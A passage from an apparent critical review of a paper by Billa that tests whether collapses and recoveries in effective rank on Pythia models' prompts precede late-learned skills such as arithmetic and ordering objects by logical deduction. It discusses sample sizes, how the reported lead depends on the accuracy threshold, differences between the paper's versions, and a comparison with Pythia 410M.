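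Sample size is therefore a plausible reason for the negative results on the four or five smallest sets, but a poor explanation for arithmetic, which had the most prompts and the clearest late change. Repeating the analysis with several thousand prompts per skill would take little compute and show which negative results persist.

### The exception on logical deduction

For the later version, Billa screened seven more benchmarks for a task that Pythia 2.8B learns late, and chose one that requires working out the order of several objects. The model scored 0 per cent up to step 10,000, 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at the end of training. Effective rank on these prompts had recovered by step 1,000, about 49,000 steps before the 24 per cent score, and this gap is the reported lead.

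The length of the lead depends on when the skill counts as acquired. Billa measured it to step 50,000, when accuracy was 24 per cent. The model met the 50 per cent criterion used for the small transformers only at the end of the run, which would make the lead about 142,000 steps. By the same reasoning, the arithmetic change near step 65,000 also had a lead, because effective rank on the arithmetic prompts had reached its minimum by step 256. The paper's first version reported no distinct signal for arithmetic, while the later version treats the same sequence as a precursor.

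In Pythia 410M, effective rank on the same prompts also collapsed at step 32, to 6.8 compared with 7.8 in the larger model. The smaller model's accuracy peaked at 28 per cent at step 100,000 and then fell to 4 per cent, while the larger model kept improving at the task. Tracking effective rank through the collapse would therefore have given a developer no early warning of this difference.
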